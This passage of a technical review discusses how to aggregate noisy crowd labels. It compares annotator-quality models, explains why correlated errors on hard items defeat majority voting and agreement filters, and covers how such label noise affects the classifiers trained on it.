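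The difficulty term has a clearer effect on confidence. A method is well *calibrated* if, for example, the labels to which it gives an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. GLAD had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy than Dawid–Skene on the film reviews (0.048 against 0.066), the entailment data (0.038 against 0.066) and CIFAR-10N (0.007 against 0.015). Dawid–Skene had the smaller gap on the animals, where annotators often confuse particular pairs of species. The overall pattern is roughly what we would expect from GLAD's formula, because an item's difficulty directly changes the confidence in its label and only indirectly changes the label.

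Singer and colleagues used more datasets, 33 in all, of which 22 had two classes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each class that a method labels correctly. They also tested their own model, CC-Rasch, which gives annotators a separate ability, and items a separate difficulty, for each class. The averages for the two-class datasets were:

| Datasets | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | CC-Rasch |
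|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 80.9% | 84.4% | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| 13 with at least 10 labels per item | 80.1% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| 4 with fewer than 5 labels per item | 78.6% | 78.5% | 73.2% | 79.3% |

(The paper's text gives smaller numbers of datasets, but the averages match its detailed results only with the numbers used here.) GLAD's difficulty term helped less than Dawid–Skene's separate error rates for the two classes. Adding difficulty to the separate error rates, as CC-Rasch does, raised the average over all 22 datasets by only 0.3 percentage points. Results varied greatly between datasets, with standard deviations of 9 to 15 points.

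GLAD's poor average with few labels comes largely from one dataset, in which people judged whether documents were relevant to a search. GLAD found 8% of the rarer class there, while the majority vote found 43%. GLAD's F1 score was higher than the majority vote's on two of the other three datasets and slightly lower on the third. Four datasets are too few to establish how GLAD performs when labels are scarce, but they show that it can fail badly.

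Singer and colleagues designed CC-Rasch mainly to find more items of the rarer class. It found 86% of them on average, against 81% for Dawid–Skene, but this gain can come with many false positives. On a set of product comparisons with three labels per item, CC-Rasch found 83% of the rarer class and Dawid–Skene found 64%, but CC-Rasch had the lower F1 score, 0.71 against 0.84.

Researchers have also used such models to build answer keys. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) gathered 496,377 yes-or-no answers about 16,577 photographs of skin diseases from 933 online workers with medical knowledge. They used a model inspired by item response theory to combine the answers, and medical experts then reviewed a sample. The project had about 30 answers per photograph, spread over three kinds of question, and about 530 per worker, which is far more data for estimating difficulty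 than most projects have. The workers agreed less about whether a diagnosis was clearly wrong than about whether two photographs were near-duplicates.

### Using the estimates to train classifiers

Wullschleger and colleagues also tested whether the estimated abilities and difficulties help in training a classifier. In one approach, the classifier trained at each stage only on items whose difficulty was at or below its current estimated ability, so the harder items came later. In the other, they trained the classifier together with an IRT model of the annotators' errors. They compared both approaches with training on majority-vote labels and with several existing methods for learning from many annotators, and repeated every test ten times.

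No method was significantly better than majority-vote labels on both F1 and calibration. AnnotMix, an existing method that trains on blends of items and of annotators, had the best F1 scores overall but appeared poorly calibrated. Only training on easier items first, with difficulties from the one-parameter model, improved the averages on both measures, and its calibration gain was not significant. The researchers didn't tune each method's settings because they lacked the computing power, so the ranking could change with tuning.

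A further test used two of the datasets, with the labels of 10% of the training items deliberately corrupted. Only the same easier-first method both reduced memorisation of the corrupted labels and improved performance on new items, although the improvement on new items was again not significant.

IRT did help on artificial labels that met its assumptions. Wullschleger and colleagues generated these labels from a two-parameter IRT model, with about 45% of them wrong. The classifiers that used IRT beat the best existing method, but only when each item had enough labels. The researchers think the models could not estimate discrimination correctly with fewer labels. The weaker results on real data may therefore reflect both a shortage of labels and errors that don't follow the IRT curves.

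### More detailed descriptions of an item

A single difficulty value for each item doesn't describe which wrong labels people are likely to give it. Han and colleagues mention a photograph of a border collie that people may mistake for one other breed, and a photograph in which nobody can tell what is there. Both may have the same error rate, but the wrong labels will be concentrated on one class for the first photograph and spread over many for the second.

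The most flexible model would have a separate confusion matrix for every pair of annotator and item. With ten classes, each matrix would have 90 unknowns and only one label to estimate them from, so practical models need strong restrictions. In models with class corrections, the item can change the chance of a correct answer, while a table specific to the annotator determines which wrong class is likely. In CC-Rasch, the item has a different difficulty for each possible true class, but all wrong answers are equally likely.

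People may also find different items hard because they have different skills. In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Welinder, Branson and colleagues represented each image as a point in a space with several dimensions. Each annotator has a weight for every dimension and a threshold for answering "yes". One annotator might rely mainly on the shape of a bird's beak and another on its colour, so a photograph could be hard for the first and easy for the second. A model with one ability per person would treat their disagreement as noise. A model with several dimensions can be used to identify groups of annotators who apply different standards, but it has more unknowns to estimate for every image and person.

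Another way to make better use of a few labels is to predict difficulty from an item's features. Han and colleagues suggest features such as sentence length or the number of answers offered. If long sentences are generally harder, the model can predict more errors on a new long sentence before anybody has labelled it. The prediction can be wrong when an item is hard for another reason, such as an ambiguous word in a short sentence.

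Wullschleger and colleagues trained a classifier and an IRT model together, and used the classifier's internal representation of each item to adjust the item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor. On CIFAR-10H, this raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.885 with majority-vote labels to between 0.918 and 0.921. On the animals that look alike, it lowered the score from 0.798 to between 0.777 and 0.784. These models also need the items' features as well as their labels. Singer and colleagues left one such model out of their comparison because many of their datasets contained only labels.

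### When the extra parameters are worth having

The estimate of an item's difficulty depends mainly on the labels it received, which usually come from only a few people. If each person has an 80% chance of labelling the item correctly, the share of correct labels has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points with five labellers and 6 points with 51. Without an answer key, it is also uncertain which labels are correct.

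Suppose five equally able annotators label each item and we choose the difficulty that makes the votes on that item most probable, with no prior assumptions. The best-fitting accuracy is 100% for a unanimous item, 79% for a 4–1 vote and 50% for a 3–2 vote. The resulting confidence in the majority is 100%, 98% and 50%, whereas for annotators like B the majority is right on 97%, 74% and 49% of these items. The estimate is very good for 3–2 votes, but for 4–1 votes it is hardly better than the Dawid–Skene model's 98.5%, because one dissenter out of five is weak evidence that an item is hard. Prior assumptions help, especially if the model estimates the typical spread of difficulty from the whole dataset, as the models of Wullschleger and colleagues do.

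The more labels each annotator gives, the more detailed a description of that person the data can support. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of unknowns in the Dawid–Skene model grows with the number of annotators times the square of the number of classes, and that the number of labels must grow at least as fast. The 20 people who labelled the animals gave about 2,600 labels each, or 12 per unknown in their confusion matrices, and Dawid–Skene did clearly better than the majority vote. In CIFAR-10N, each person gave about 200 labels, or two per unknown, and Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote.

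The music dataset is a partial exception. It has fewer labels than the confusion matrices have unknowns, but Dawid–Skene still improved greatly on the majority vote. The 44 annotators differed so much in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, that even rough estimates of their quality were useful. MACE and GLAD, which describe each annotator much more simply, did even better. In the two CIFAR-10 datasets, the standard deviation was only about 6 points, and no model improved much on the majority vote.

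Finally, the items must really differ in difficulty. If five annotators like Supervisor A label 1,000 equally hard items, we expect about 256 of the items to split the vote 3–2 by chance alone. The majority is right on 80% of these, as the one-coin Dawid–Skene model predicts. A model that estimated each item's difficulty separately from its five votes would treat the 256 items as impossibly hard and give the majority label only 50% confidence. Telling whether the annotators are like A or like B requires the share of unanimous items in the whole set, because the votes on one item are not enough.

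## Pooling several annotators when they fail on the same items

Many projects collect several labels per item so that annotators can outvote one another's mistakes. The mathematical case for this is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, and each voter independently has the same probability of being right. As the group grows, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards 100% if that probability is above one half and falls towards zero if it is below.

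With five annotators, the majority is wrong when at least three of them err. If each errs with probability $e$, the chance of this is

$$10e^3(1-e)^2 + 5e^4(1-e) + e^5$$

For annotators like Supervisor A, $e$ is 0.2 on every item, so the formula gives a majority error rate of 5.8%, or 58 wrong labels out of 1,000, compared with 200 for a single annotator. For annotators like B, we apply the formula to easy and hard items separately. The majority makes about one error on the 700 easy items. On the 300 hard items, it is wrong 59% of the time, which is worse than the 55% for a single annotator. Pooling therefore reduces the total only from 200 errors to the 179 counted earlier.

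| Annotators per item | A: wrong labels | B: wrong, easy items | B: wrong, hard items | B: wrong, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 35 | 165 | 200 |
| 3 | 104 | 5 | 172 | 177.5 |
| 5 | 58 | 1 | 178 | 179 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0 | 208 | 208 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 253 | 253 |

Three is the best number of annotators like B. With 19 or more, the majority makes more errors than one annotator working alone.

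The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the theorem that allows for misleading cases. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which each voter has exactly a 50% chance of being right. If B is right 45% of the time on every hard item, the limit is 70%. If, as in the earlier alternative, B guesses on 240 of them and is usually wrong on the other 60, the limit is $0.70 + 0.24/2$, or 82%.

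This version guarantees that larger groups do better only if, for any margin, voters' accuracy is also above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. B fails this condition because accuracy is 45% on 300 items and 55% on none. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* also gives an example in which larger groups of economists perform worse when they face only two types of problem.

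### Why the errors coincide

Annotators can make correlated errors even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about voters, who can be subject to the same influences, such as misleading evidence, without influencing one another. An item's difficulty is one of these influences, which is why clinicians tend to err on the same borderline patients.

We can calculate how strongly difficulty correlates their errors. Let $e_j$ be the chance that an annotator mislabels item $j$, and suppose that two such annotators err independently on any given item. The chance that both are wrong about a randomly chosen item is the average of $e_j^2$. If their errors were independent over the whole set, it would be the square of the average $e_j$. The difference is the covariance of their errors, and it equals the variance of the error rate across items:

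$$\text{Cov} = \overline{e_j^2} - \left(\overline{e_j}\right)^2 = \text{Var}(e_j)$$

For B, this is $0.0925 - 0.04 = 0.0525$. Dividing by the variance of a single annotator's errors, $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, gives a correlation of about 0.33. For A, the error rate doesn't vary, so the correlation is zero.

Pooling can still work when annotators' errors are correlated. A milder version of B might make 70 errors on the easy items and 130 on the hard ones, where its error rate would be 43%. The errors of two such annotators have a correlation of 0.15. A majority of five makes about 119 errors, twice as many as with annotators like A, but a majority of 101 makes only about 26. Adding votes keeps helping, though slowly, because no item has an error rate above one half.

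### Keeping only the items on which annotators agree

Another way to use several labels is to discard every item on which the annotators disagree. Two annotators like A agree on 680 of the 1,000 items, and 40 of the agreed labels are wrong, or 5.9%. Two annotators like B agree on 785 items, but about 92 of those labels are wrong, or 11.8%. Requiring more annotators to agree gives these results:

| Annotators who must all agree | A: items kept | A: labels wrong | B: items kept | B: labels wrong | B: hard items kept | B: labels wrong on those hard items |
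|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 680 | 5.9% | 785 | 11.8% | 152 | 60% |
| 3 | 520 | 1.5% | 678 | 7.4% | 77 | 65% |
| 5 | 328 | 0.1% | 562 | 2.7% | 21 | 73% |

For B, the filter improves the set mainly by removing hard items. The labels on the hard items that remain are less accurate than those on the hard items as a whole, because these annotators are more likely to agree on the wrong answer than on the right one. A project that wanted a reliable set of hard items would keep 21 of the original 300, most of them mislabelled.

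Standard measures of agreement would not warn of this. The usual one is kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $P_A$ for the agreement $P_E$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_A - P_E}{1 - P_E}$$

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then 0.36 for two annotators like A and 0.57 for two like B. Anyone choosing between the teams by kappa would pick B's, although pooling works far better for A's.

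Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, worked out how many hard items survive such a filter. They used the easy/hard model described earlier, in which everyone labels easy items correctly and each annotator in effect tosses a coin, possibly a biased one, on hard items. Every disagreement must then come from a hard item, but other hard items pass as easy because the coins happen to match. Let $p$ be the chance that all the annotators agree on a hard item. If every number of hard items is equally likely beforehand, then after $d$ disagreements the probability that there are $h$ hard items is proportional to

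$$\binom{h}{d}\,p^{\,h-d}$$

Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items. With fair coins, $p$ is one half, so the 100 disagreements should be about half of the hard items, and about 100 more hard items should be among the agreed ones. The upper limit at 95% confidence is 125, or about 14% of the 900. Yet kappa is 0.8 here, above the 0.67 that researchers commonly require. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman applied the model to a real project in which two people had classified 992 noun phrases and disagreed on 121, and the limit was 15%.

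Adding annotators makes chance agreement rarer. With a third annotator, the limit in the example falls from about 14% to 7.7%. With five annotators who are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, the limit is 5%, although kappa would probably be only about 0.64. A project's labels can therefore fail the usual test of agreement and still include a large, reliable subset.

These percentages count hard items, not wrong labels. If a hard item has a true label, a fair coin will match it half the time. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman think the correct label of a hard item cannot be determined under the current theory of the task, so they would leave such items out of test sets. This makes comparisons between programs fairer but limits them to easy items.

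The model depends heavily on the assumption that nobody slips on an easy item. Two annotators like A disagree on 320 items, so the model would give an estimate of about 640 hard items, even though no item is harder than the rest. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that the model needs to allow for such slips if there are many annotators, and that there may be several degrees of hardness. They defend coin tosses as a first approximation because, in their work on metaphor, some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same texts again four to eight weeks later. But independent coin tosses can't describe an item on which most people tend to give the same wrong answer.

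### Wrong majorities that look like easy items

Suppose 90 out of 100 annotators answer "yes" to a question. Perhaps the true answer is "yes" and each annotator had a 90% chance of getting it right. Or perhaps the true answer is "no" and each had only a 10% chance. The probability of the observed votes is the same either way:

$$\binom{100}{90}(0.9)^{90}(0.1)^{10}$$

A thousand more votes would give a better estimate of the 90%, but would not help to decide whether the majority is right.

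The Dawid–Skene model has a similar ambiguity when all the labels are reversed at once, and assuming that annotators are right on average removes it. That assumption doesn't help with a single item, because annotators can be wrong about one item in a thousand and still be right on average. Models with item difficulties must also assume that very misleading items are rare. Han and colleagues, for example, give difficulty a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing floor, annotators with an ability of 2 are right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 12% of the time on an item of difficulty 4. The prior density is about 3,000 times as high at 0 as at 4, so the model will give a much higher probability to the explanation that the item is easy and the majority is right, which is sensible for most items.

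Differences in accuracy between annotators can provide some evidence about the correct answer. If the ten people who answered "no" were also the most accurate on other items, their dissent should count for more. This works only if the misleading item requires the same skill as the other items, and if the annotators differ enough in that skill.

### Confidence follows the majority

Confidence could help in pooling answers if people feel less sure of themselves on misleading items. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had students answer two-choice questions alone and rate their confidence. He then paired the students for analysis, took the more confident member's answer to each question, and compared these answers with those of the member who was more accurate overall. On questions about which of two randomly paired European countries has the larger area, the more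 confident member was right 81.4% of the time and the more accurate member 78.4%.

In two other tasks, students judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. These sets deliberately included pairs that most people got wrong, and the results there were very different:

| Whose answer counts | Correct when most people are right | Correct when most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
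| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| More accurate member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Less confident member | 79.2% | 31.9% |

Following the more confident member was therefore the worst choice when most people were wrong. Luck in sorting the items can't explain such low scores, because another 50 students judged the same pairs and got only about 25% of the misleading ones right. General-knowledge questions gave a similar pattern, but the more confident member's disadvantage on the 13 misleading questions was not statistically significant.

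Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, had already found that people are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones on questions that most people answer correctly, and less confident in their correct answers on questions that most people answer wrongly. Koriat's explanation is that people draw on much the same clues and feel confident when the clues that come to mind agree. Someone asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney may remember many things about Sydney, none of which bears on the question.

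These experiments do not show how common misleading items are, since 8 of the 40 line pairs and 16 of the 40 shape pairs were misleading by design. The questions comparing the areas of randomly paired countries are a better guide. Of the 87 that at least one student got wrong, Koriat reports 9 on which the students who chose the wrong country were more confident than those who chose the right one. In a comment on the findings quoted by the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether anything could identify in advance the problems that mislead a crowd.

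### Asking people to predict other people's answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proved that votes and confidence ratings are not always enough, even from ideal reasoners. They constructed two questions, one about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The votes and confidence ratings are identical, but the correct answers are opposite. What differs is how many people the respondents expect to answer "yes":

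| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

When most annotators make the same mistake, one remedy is to choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predict. For example, most people may wrongly answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual vote, which makes "no" surprisingly popular even though it loses the vote.

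In the theoretical model, everyone knows how people would vote if "yes" were correct and how they would vote if "no" were correct, but not which is correct. If 60% would vote "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and 90% when it is "yes", the average prediction of the "yes" vote falls between 60% and 90%. An actual "yes" vote of 60% is then lower than predicted, which points to "no", and one of 90% is higher than predicted, which points to "yes".

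Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, which included state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The art prices show the problem the method corrects. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Most of them reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared assumption once for each person who held it.

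The size of the gain depended on the questions. On state capitals, errors fell by 48%, but every question asked whether a state's most populous city was its capital, and informed people can easily foresee that others will get this wrong. On trivia, errors fell by only 14%, even though the researchers had picked questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them in a pilot. For 81% of the trivia questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the surprisingly popular answer was usually just the majority answer.

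The method assumes that some people know the right answer, or have evidence for it, and that respondents have a fair idea of what others will say. If nobody has noticed the flaw in a piece of work, there is no informed minority to identify. The method also needs a fairly large group. The studies had between 20 and 51 respondents, except that 25 dermatologists were split between two sets of photographs. In a group of five, one person's vote changes the result by 20 percentage points, which can easily exceed the difference between the predicted and actual vote.

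### Modelling correlated annotators

Statisticians can also drop the assumption that errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader's answer with some probability, and models that assign a correlation to each pair of voters. If four annotators rely on the same web page, such a model can treat their four votes as little more than one.

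To do this without an answer key, the model has to identify the four from their votes, for instance because they agree with one another much more than with anyone else. Shared difficulty produces no such pattern among annotators like B, since it raises every pair's agreement equally. A model with a difficulty term can account for this effect, but it still has to assume that annotators are right more often than not on the hard items.

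### Adding expert labels

The most direct remedy is to have an expert label some of the items. With five annotators like B and an expert who is always right, having the expert relabel the 200 or so items with a 3–2 vote reduces the number of wrong labels from 179 to 77. Relabelling 200 items chosen at random would leave about 143. If the expert relabels both the 3–2 items and the 238 items with a 4–1 vote, 15 wrong labels remain, all among the 562 unanimous items.

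This strategy assumes that disagreement marks the items most likely to be mislabelled, but it fails on strongly misleading items. If each annotator has a 90% chance of choosing the wrong answer, five of them are unanimously wrong 59% of the time and produce a 3–2 vote for the wrong answer only 7% of the time. To find such items, the expert must also check a random sample of the unanimous ones. For annotators like B, a sample of 100 would contain about three errors, enough to suggest a problem but too few to correct it.

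Experts can also supply *control items*, whose answers are known, to measure the annotators' errors. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this for numerical estimates in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. In one dataset, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household products, and all tended to guess too low. Averaging their guesses can't remove this shared error, which can't be detected from the guesses alone. With control items, one can measure each person's bias and subtract it from their other answers.

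Liu and colleagues found that a few control items are enough if the model of the annotators' errors is correct. When the control items alone determine each person's bias, the best number is roughly the square root of the number of items that person answers, so about 10 out of 100. A method that estimates the biases and the unknown answers together needs even fewer. But when they deliberately used a wrong model in a simulation, this joint method needed almost half the items to be controls and was still less accurate than the simpler one.

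Subtracting a bias works only if people have the same bias on the control items as on the rest. That is plausible for prices but not for errors that depend on difficulty. If a project uses only easy control items, which are the easiest to write, B will appear to be 95% accurate. Control items drawn at random would give the correct average of 80%, but only hard ones would show that B is right less than half the time on hard items. An expert has to label those hard controls correctly, and even specialists may disagree about the answers, as they did on the disputed medical questions.

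## Training a learner on labels that fail on hard items

Pooling removes nearly all of Supervisor A's errors but few of B's. Many projects instead collect one label per item, train a student on those labels, and rely on training to average out the mistakes. This often works, because one horse mislabelled as a deer has little influence among hundreds of correctly labelled horses. Whether it works for A and B depends on how their errors affect which rule the student learns.

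### Why uniform noise does little harm

Take a two-choice task in which the supervisor mislabels every item with the same probability $e$. A *rule* is any fixed way of answering the items, and its true error $R$ is the share it gets wrong. Where the rule is right, it disagrees with the supervisor only if the label is wrong, which has probability $e$. Where the rule is wrong, it disagrees whenever the label is right, which has probability $1-e$. The rule's expected disagreement with the labels is therefore

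$$D = e(1-R) + (1-e)R = e + (1-2e)R$$

Training can directly reduce only $D$. But if $e$ is below one half, $D$ increases linearly with $R$, so the rule with the fewest true errors also disagrees least with the labels. Diochnos describes this kind of noise as preserving the expected ordering of the rules.

A rule with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of A's labels, and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The noise narrows the gap between the rules from 5 points to 3, so a student needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels to detect it. With enough labels, the student will still choose the better rule and can become more accurate than A. A perfect rule would disagree with A on the 20% of items that A labels wrongly.

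### When the error rate varies by item

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, repeat the calculation with an error rate $e(x)$ that differs between items. For $N$ equally common items, it gives

$$D = \overline{e(x)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\,:\,\text{rule is wrong}} \bigl(1-2e(x)\bigr)$$

The first term is the supervisor's average error, which is the same for every rule. The second adds up the rule's mistakes, each weighted by $1-2e(x)$. The weight is 1 for an item that the supervisor always labels correctly and shrinks to zero as the error rate approaches one half. When the error rate is above one half, the weight is negative, so the student reduces its disagreement with the supervisor by getting the item wrong.

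The table compares a perfect rule with one that is right on every easy item and wrong on every hard one. It assumes that all hard items have the same error rate. In the last row, B's error rate on hard items is 45% instead of 55%.

| Supervisor | Weight of an easy item | Weight of a hard item | Disagreement of the perfect rule | Disagreement of the rule that fails on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
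| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 38% |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 | 20% | 17% |
| B with 45% error on hard items | 0.9 | 0.1 | 17% | 20% |

A student that can fit any rule and has unlimited labels will reach 100% accuracy from A's labels but only 70% from B's, because it learns B's usual answer to each kind of item, and that answer is wrong on the hard ones. A majority vote approaches the same limits as more annotators are added, since the student in effect takes a vote among the labels of similar items.

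Reducing B's error on hard items to 45% restores the limit to 100%, but each hard item then has only a ninth of the weight of an easy one.

### Limited data and restricted students

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the favourable half of this result in general. If every error rate is below one half and doesn't depend on which answer is correct, the best possible rule for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. They also bound the damage when the student has not quite found that rule. Its excess true error is at most its excess disagreement with the labels multiplied by

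$$\frac{1}{1-2e_{\max}}$$

where $e_{\max}$ is the highest error rate on any item. For A the factor is about 1.7. For B with 45% error on hard items it is 10, so a student within one percentage point of the lowest possible disagreement could still make 10 points more true errors than necessary.

A student also needs more labels when they are less accurate. Suppose it answers each kind of item with the majority label for that kind. To be 95% sure of the right answer, it needs about 7 labels if each is right 80% of the time, but about 270 if each is right 55% of the time. Hard items are often unusual too, so a dataset may not contain 270 examples of each kind.

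A student that cannot fit every rule may also have to give up accuracy on some items to gain it on others. Suppose one rule gets 14 easy and 120 hard items wrong, and another gets 42 easy and 60 hard items wrong. The second is better, with 102 errors against 134, and a student trained on A's labels would choose it because those labels weight all mistakes equally. The labels in the last row of the table give mistakes on easy items a weight of 0.9 and mistakes on hard items a weight of 0.1. The weighted totals are then 24.6 for the first rule and 43.8 for the second, so a student trained on these labels would choose the first. With these weights, one mistake on an easy item counts as much as nine on hard items.

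Manwani and Sastry give an example in which the true boundary between the classes is a curve, but the learner can choose only straight lines. The best line misclassifies two points. They then set the labelling error rate at 12.5% on one of those points and 40% on three others. A line that misclassifies four points is now expected to disagree with fewer labels than the best line, even though no label is more likely to be wrong than right. They prove that this can't happen if the learner can choose a rule that classifies every point correctly.

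These results assume that the student minimises the number of disagreements, called *0–1 loss*. Finding the minimum is usually too slow on large datasets, so real programs minimise a substitute that also depends on how far each item lies from the boundary. Manwani and Sastry show that when the student learns a straight-line boundary, squared error tolerates uniform noise but not noise that varies by item. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) identifies a symmetry condition under which a substitute tolerates uniform noise. The guarantee extends to varying noise only if the best rule has zero loss on the true labels. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that, even under uniform noise, some common substitutes can leave a student with a straight-line boundary little better than random guessing.

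Noise that varies between items also makes cautious decisions harder. Suppose that some items are truly ambiguous, and a student should accept an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be acceptable. By a formula from Menon and colleagues, this threshold corresponds to a 74% chance that A would label the answer "acceptable", whatever the item. For the modified B, the threshold is 86% on easy items and 54% on hard ones, so the student would have to know each item's error rate to apply the right one.

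Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues asked in *Label Noise* (2024) how much any training method could recover. They measure the "relative signal strength" of each item's labels, which for two-choice items with a definite answer is $1-2e(x)$, or zero if that is negative. If 30% of the items have no signal, as with B, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an error below 15%, the rate from guessing on those items. A student that ignores the noise is guaranteed an error of no more than 30%, given enough data and flexibility, and with B its error is exactly 30%. Because these two bounds are close, Zhu and colleagues call ignoring the noise nearly optimal. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a lower bound proportional to the noise level. Both results concern the worst case, so a method with extra information about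 a particular supervisor may do much better.

### Hard case bias

In 2009, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov asked whether hard items in the training data can also make a learner misclassify easy test items. They called the share of easy test items misclassified for this reason *hard case bias*. In their analysis, annotators label easy items correctly and toss a fair coin for hard ones.

For a student that minimises 0–1 loss with a straight boundary, they found a worst case in which the hard items lie in a band parallel to the true boundary, separated from it by a thin strip of easy items. The labels in the band are coin tosses, so one label usually outnumbers the other. If the surplus favours the class on the other side of the boundary and exceeds the number of easy items in the strip, the student lowers its loss by moving the boundary to the far side of the band. It then gets every easy item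 in the strip wrong.

With 10,000 items, 1,500 of them hard, the surplus has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1500} \approx 39$. A surplus of two standard deviations, about 77 labels, is unlikely but possible. The student could then sacrifice up to 77 of the 8,500 easy items, a bias of 0.9%, which is close to the paper's estimate of about 1%. The surplus grows as the square root of the number of items, $N$, so the bias shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and would be about 0.09% with a million items.

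The bias shrinks only if annotators' guesses on hard items are like fair coin flips. If annotators chose the wrong side's label for 60% of the 1,500 hard items in the band, the expected surplus would be 300 and would grow in proportion to the dataset. The bias could then be about 3.5% however many items the project labelled, so a shared leaning on hard items is more dangerous than pure guessing.

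Even if hard items are labelled by the flip of a fair coin, their labels can do lasting damage to the *voted perceptron*, an algorithm that computational linguists used widely at the time. It goes through the training items one at a time and moves its boundary whenever it misclassifies one. It keeps every boundary it has had and classifies a new item by a vote among them. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov placed all the hard items far out on one side of the true boundary. Half of these items have the wrong label, and each wrong label can move the boundary a long way, because corrections are larger for items farther out. Correctly labelled easy items near the boundary can move it back only a little at a time.

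The boundary is therefore in the wrong place for most of training, and the vote misclassifies a constant share of the easy items, however large the dataset. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov proved this for a simplified version of the algorithm in which the boundary can shift but not turn. They argue that the real algorithm would behave similarly, but did not prove it. Their proof also assumes an extreme arrangement of the hard items.

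### An experiment with 20 annotators

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, looked for hard case bias in real annotations. Twenty students had read ten texts and marked, for each word's first appearance, any earlier words related to it in meaning. A word with such a link counted as "old" and a word without one as "new". They called a word easy if at least 18 of the 20 students marked it as new or at least 17 marked it as old. Words with a smaller majority of at least 12 were hard, and words with a closer vote were very hard. Just over half of the words were easy.

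They trained a linear classifier on different parts of the data, with the labels of the very hard words set by coin toss, and tested it on words it had not seen. The classifier used two measures of how closely a word was related to earlier ones. One was based on which words appear near each other in newspaper articles, and the other on WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The results are averages over 25 random splits of the data.

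| Training items | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard only | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| Easy and a weighted sample of 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |

Adding the hard items lowered accuracy on easy items by 1.7 percentage points and raised it on hard items by 1.1, and both differences were statistically significant. Adding the very hard items, whose labels were random, made no significant further difference. The classifier trained only on hard items labelled everything "new" in 24 of the 25 runs, so its scores of about 62% are roughly what always giving that answer would produce. No version scored much above this baseline on the hard items, and the easy training items contributed more to the gain than the hard ones did.

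Unlike in the worst case, the hard items lay both near the boundary and far from it, and the annotators' majority for them was usually clear. They misled the classifier because they differed from easy items with the same label. For example, "deck" had a high WordNet score for relatedness to "buy" because of rare senses to do with bribery and packets of drugs, but in the text it meant an observation deck, and most annotators considered it new. From such cases the classifier learned to discount a high WordNet score that the newspaper measure did not support. It then missed easy pairs such as "stall" and "market", whose connection also involves a rarer sense.

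The share of easy "old" words that the classifier found fell from 53.3% to 42.2%, while the share of its "old" verdicts that were correct rose from 84% to 92.1%. What it learned was therefore partly right. But with only two measures, it could not tell an appropriate rare sense from a spurious one, so the caution that suited the hard items made it miss easy ones. The loss was small, and the result comes from one subjective task and a very simple classifier.

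### Neural networks trained on human errors

A neural network can fit far more complicated rules than a linear classifier, so it has less need to misclassify easy items in order to fit hard ones, but it can memorise individual wrong labels. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with random ones, using their CIFAR-10N labels for small photographs in ten classes. For each set of human labels, they simulated another with the same confusion table. If annotators called 25% of trucks "automobile", the simulated set also had that label on 25% of trucks, but on ones picked at random. This comparison is stricter than one with uniform flips because it isolates the effect of which photographs within a class have wrong labels.

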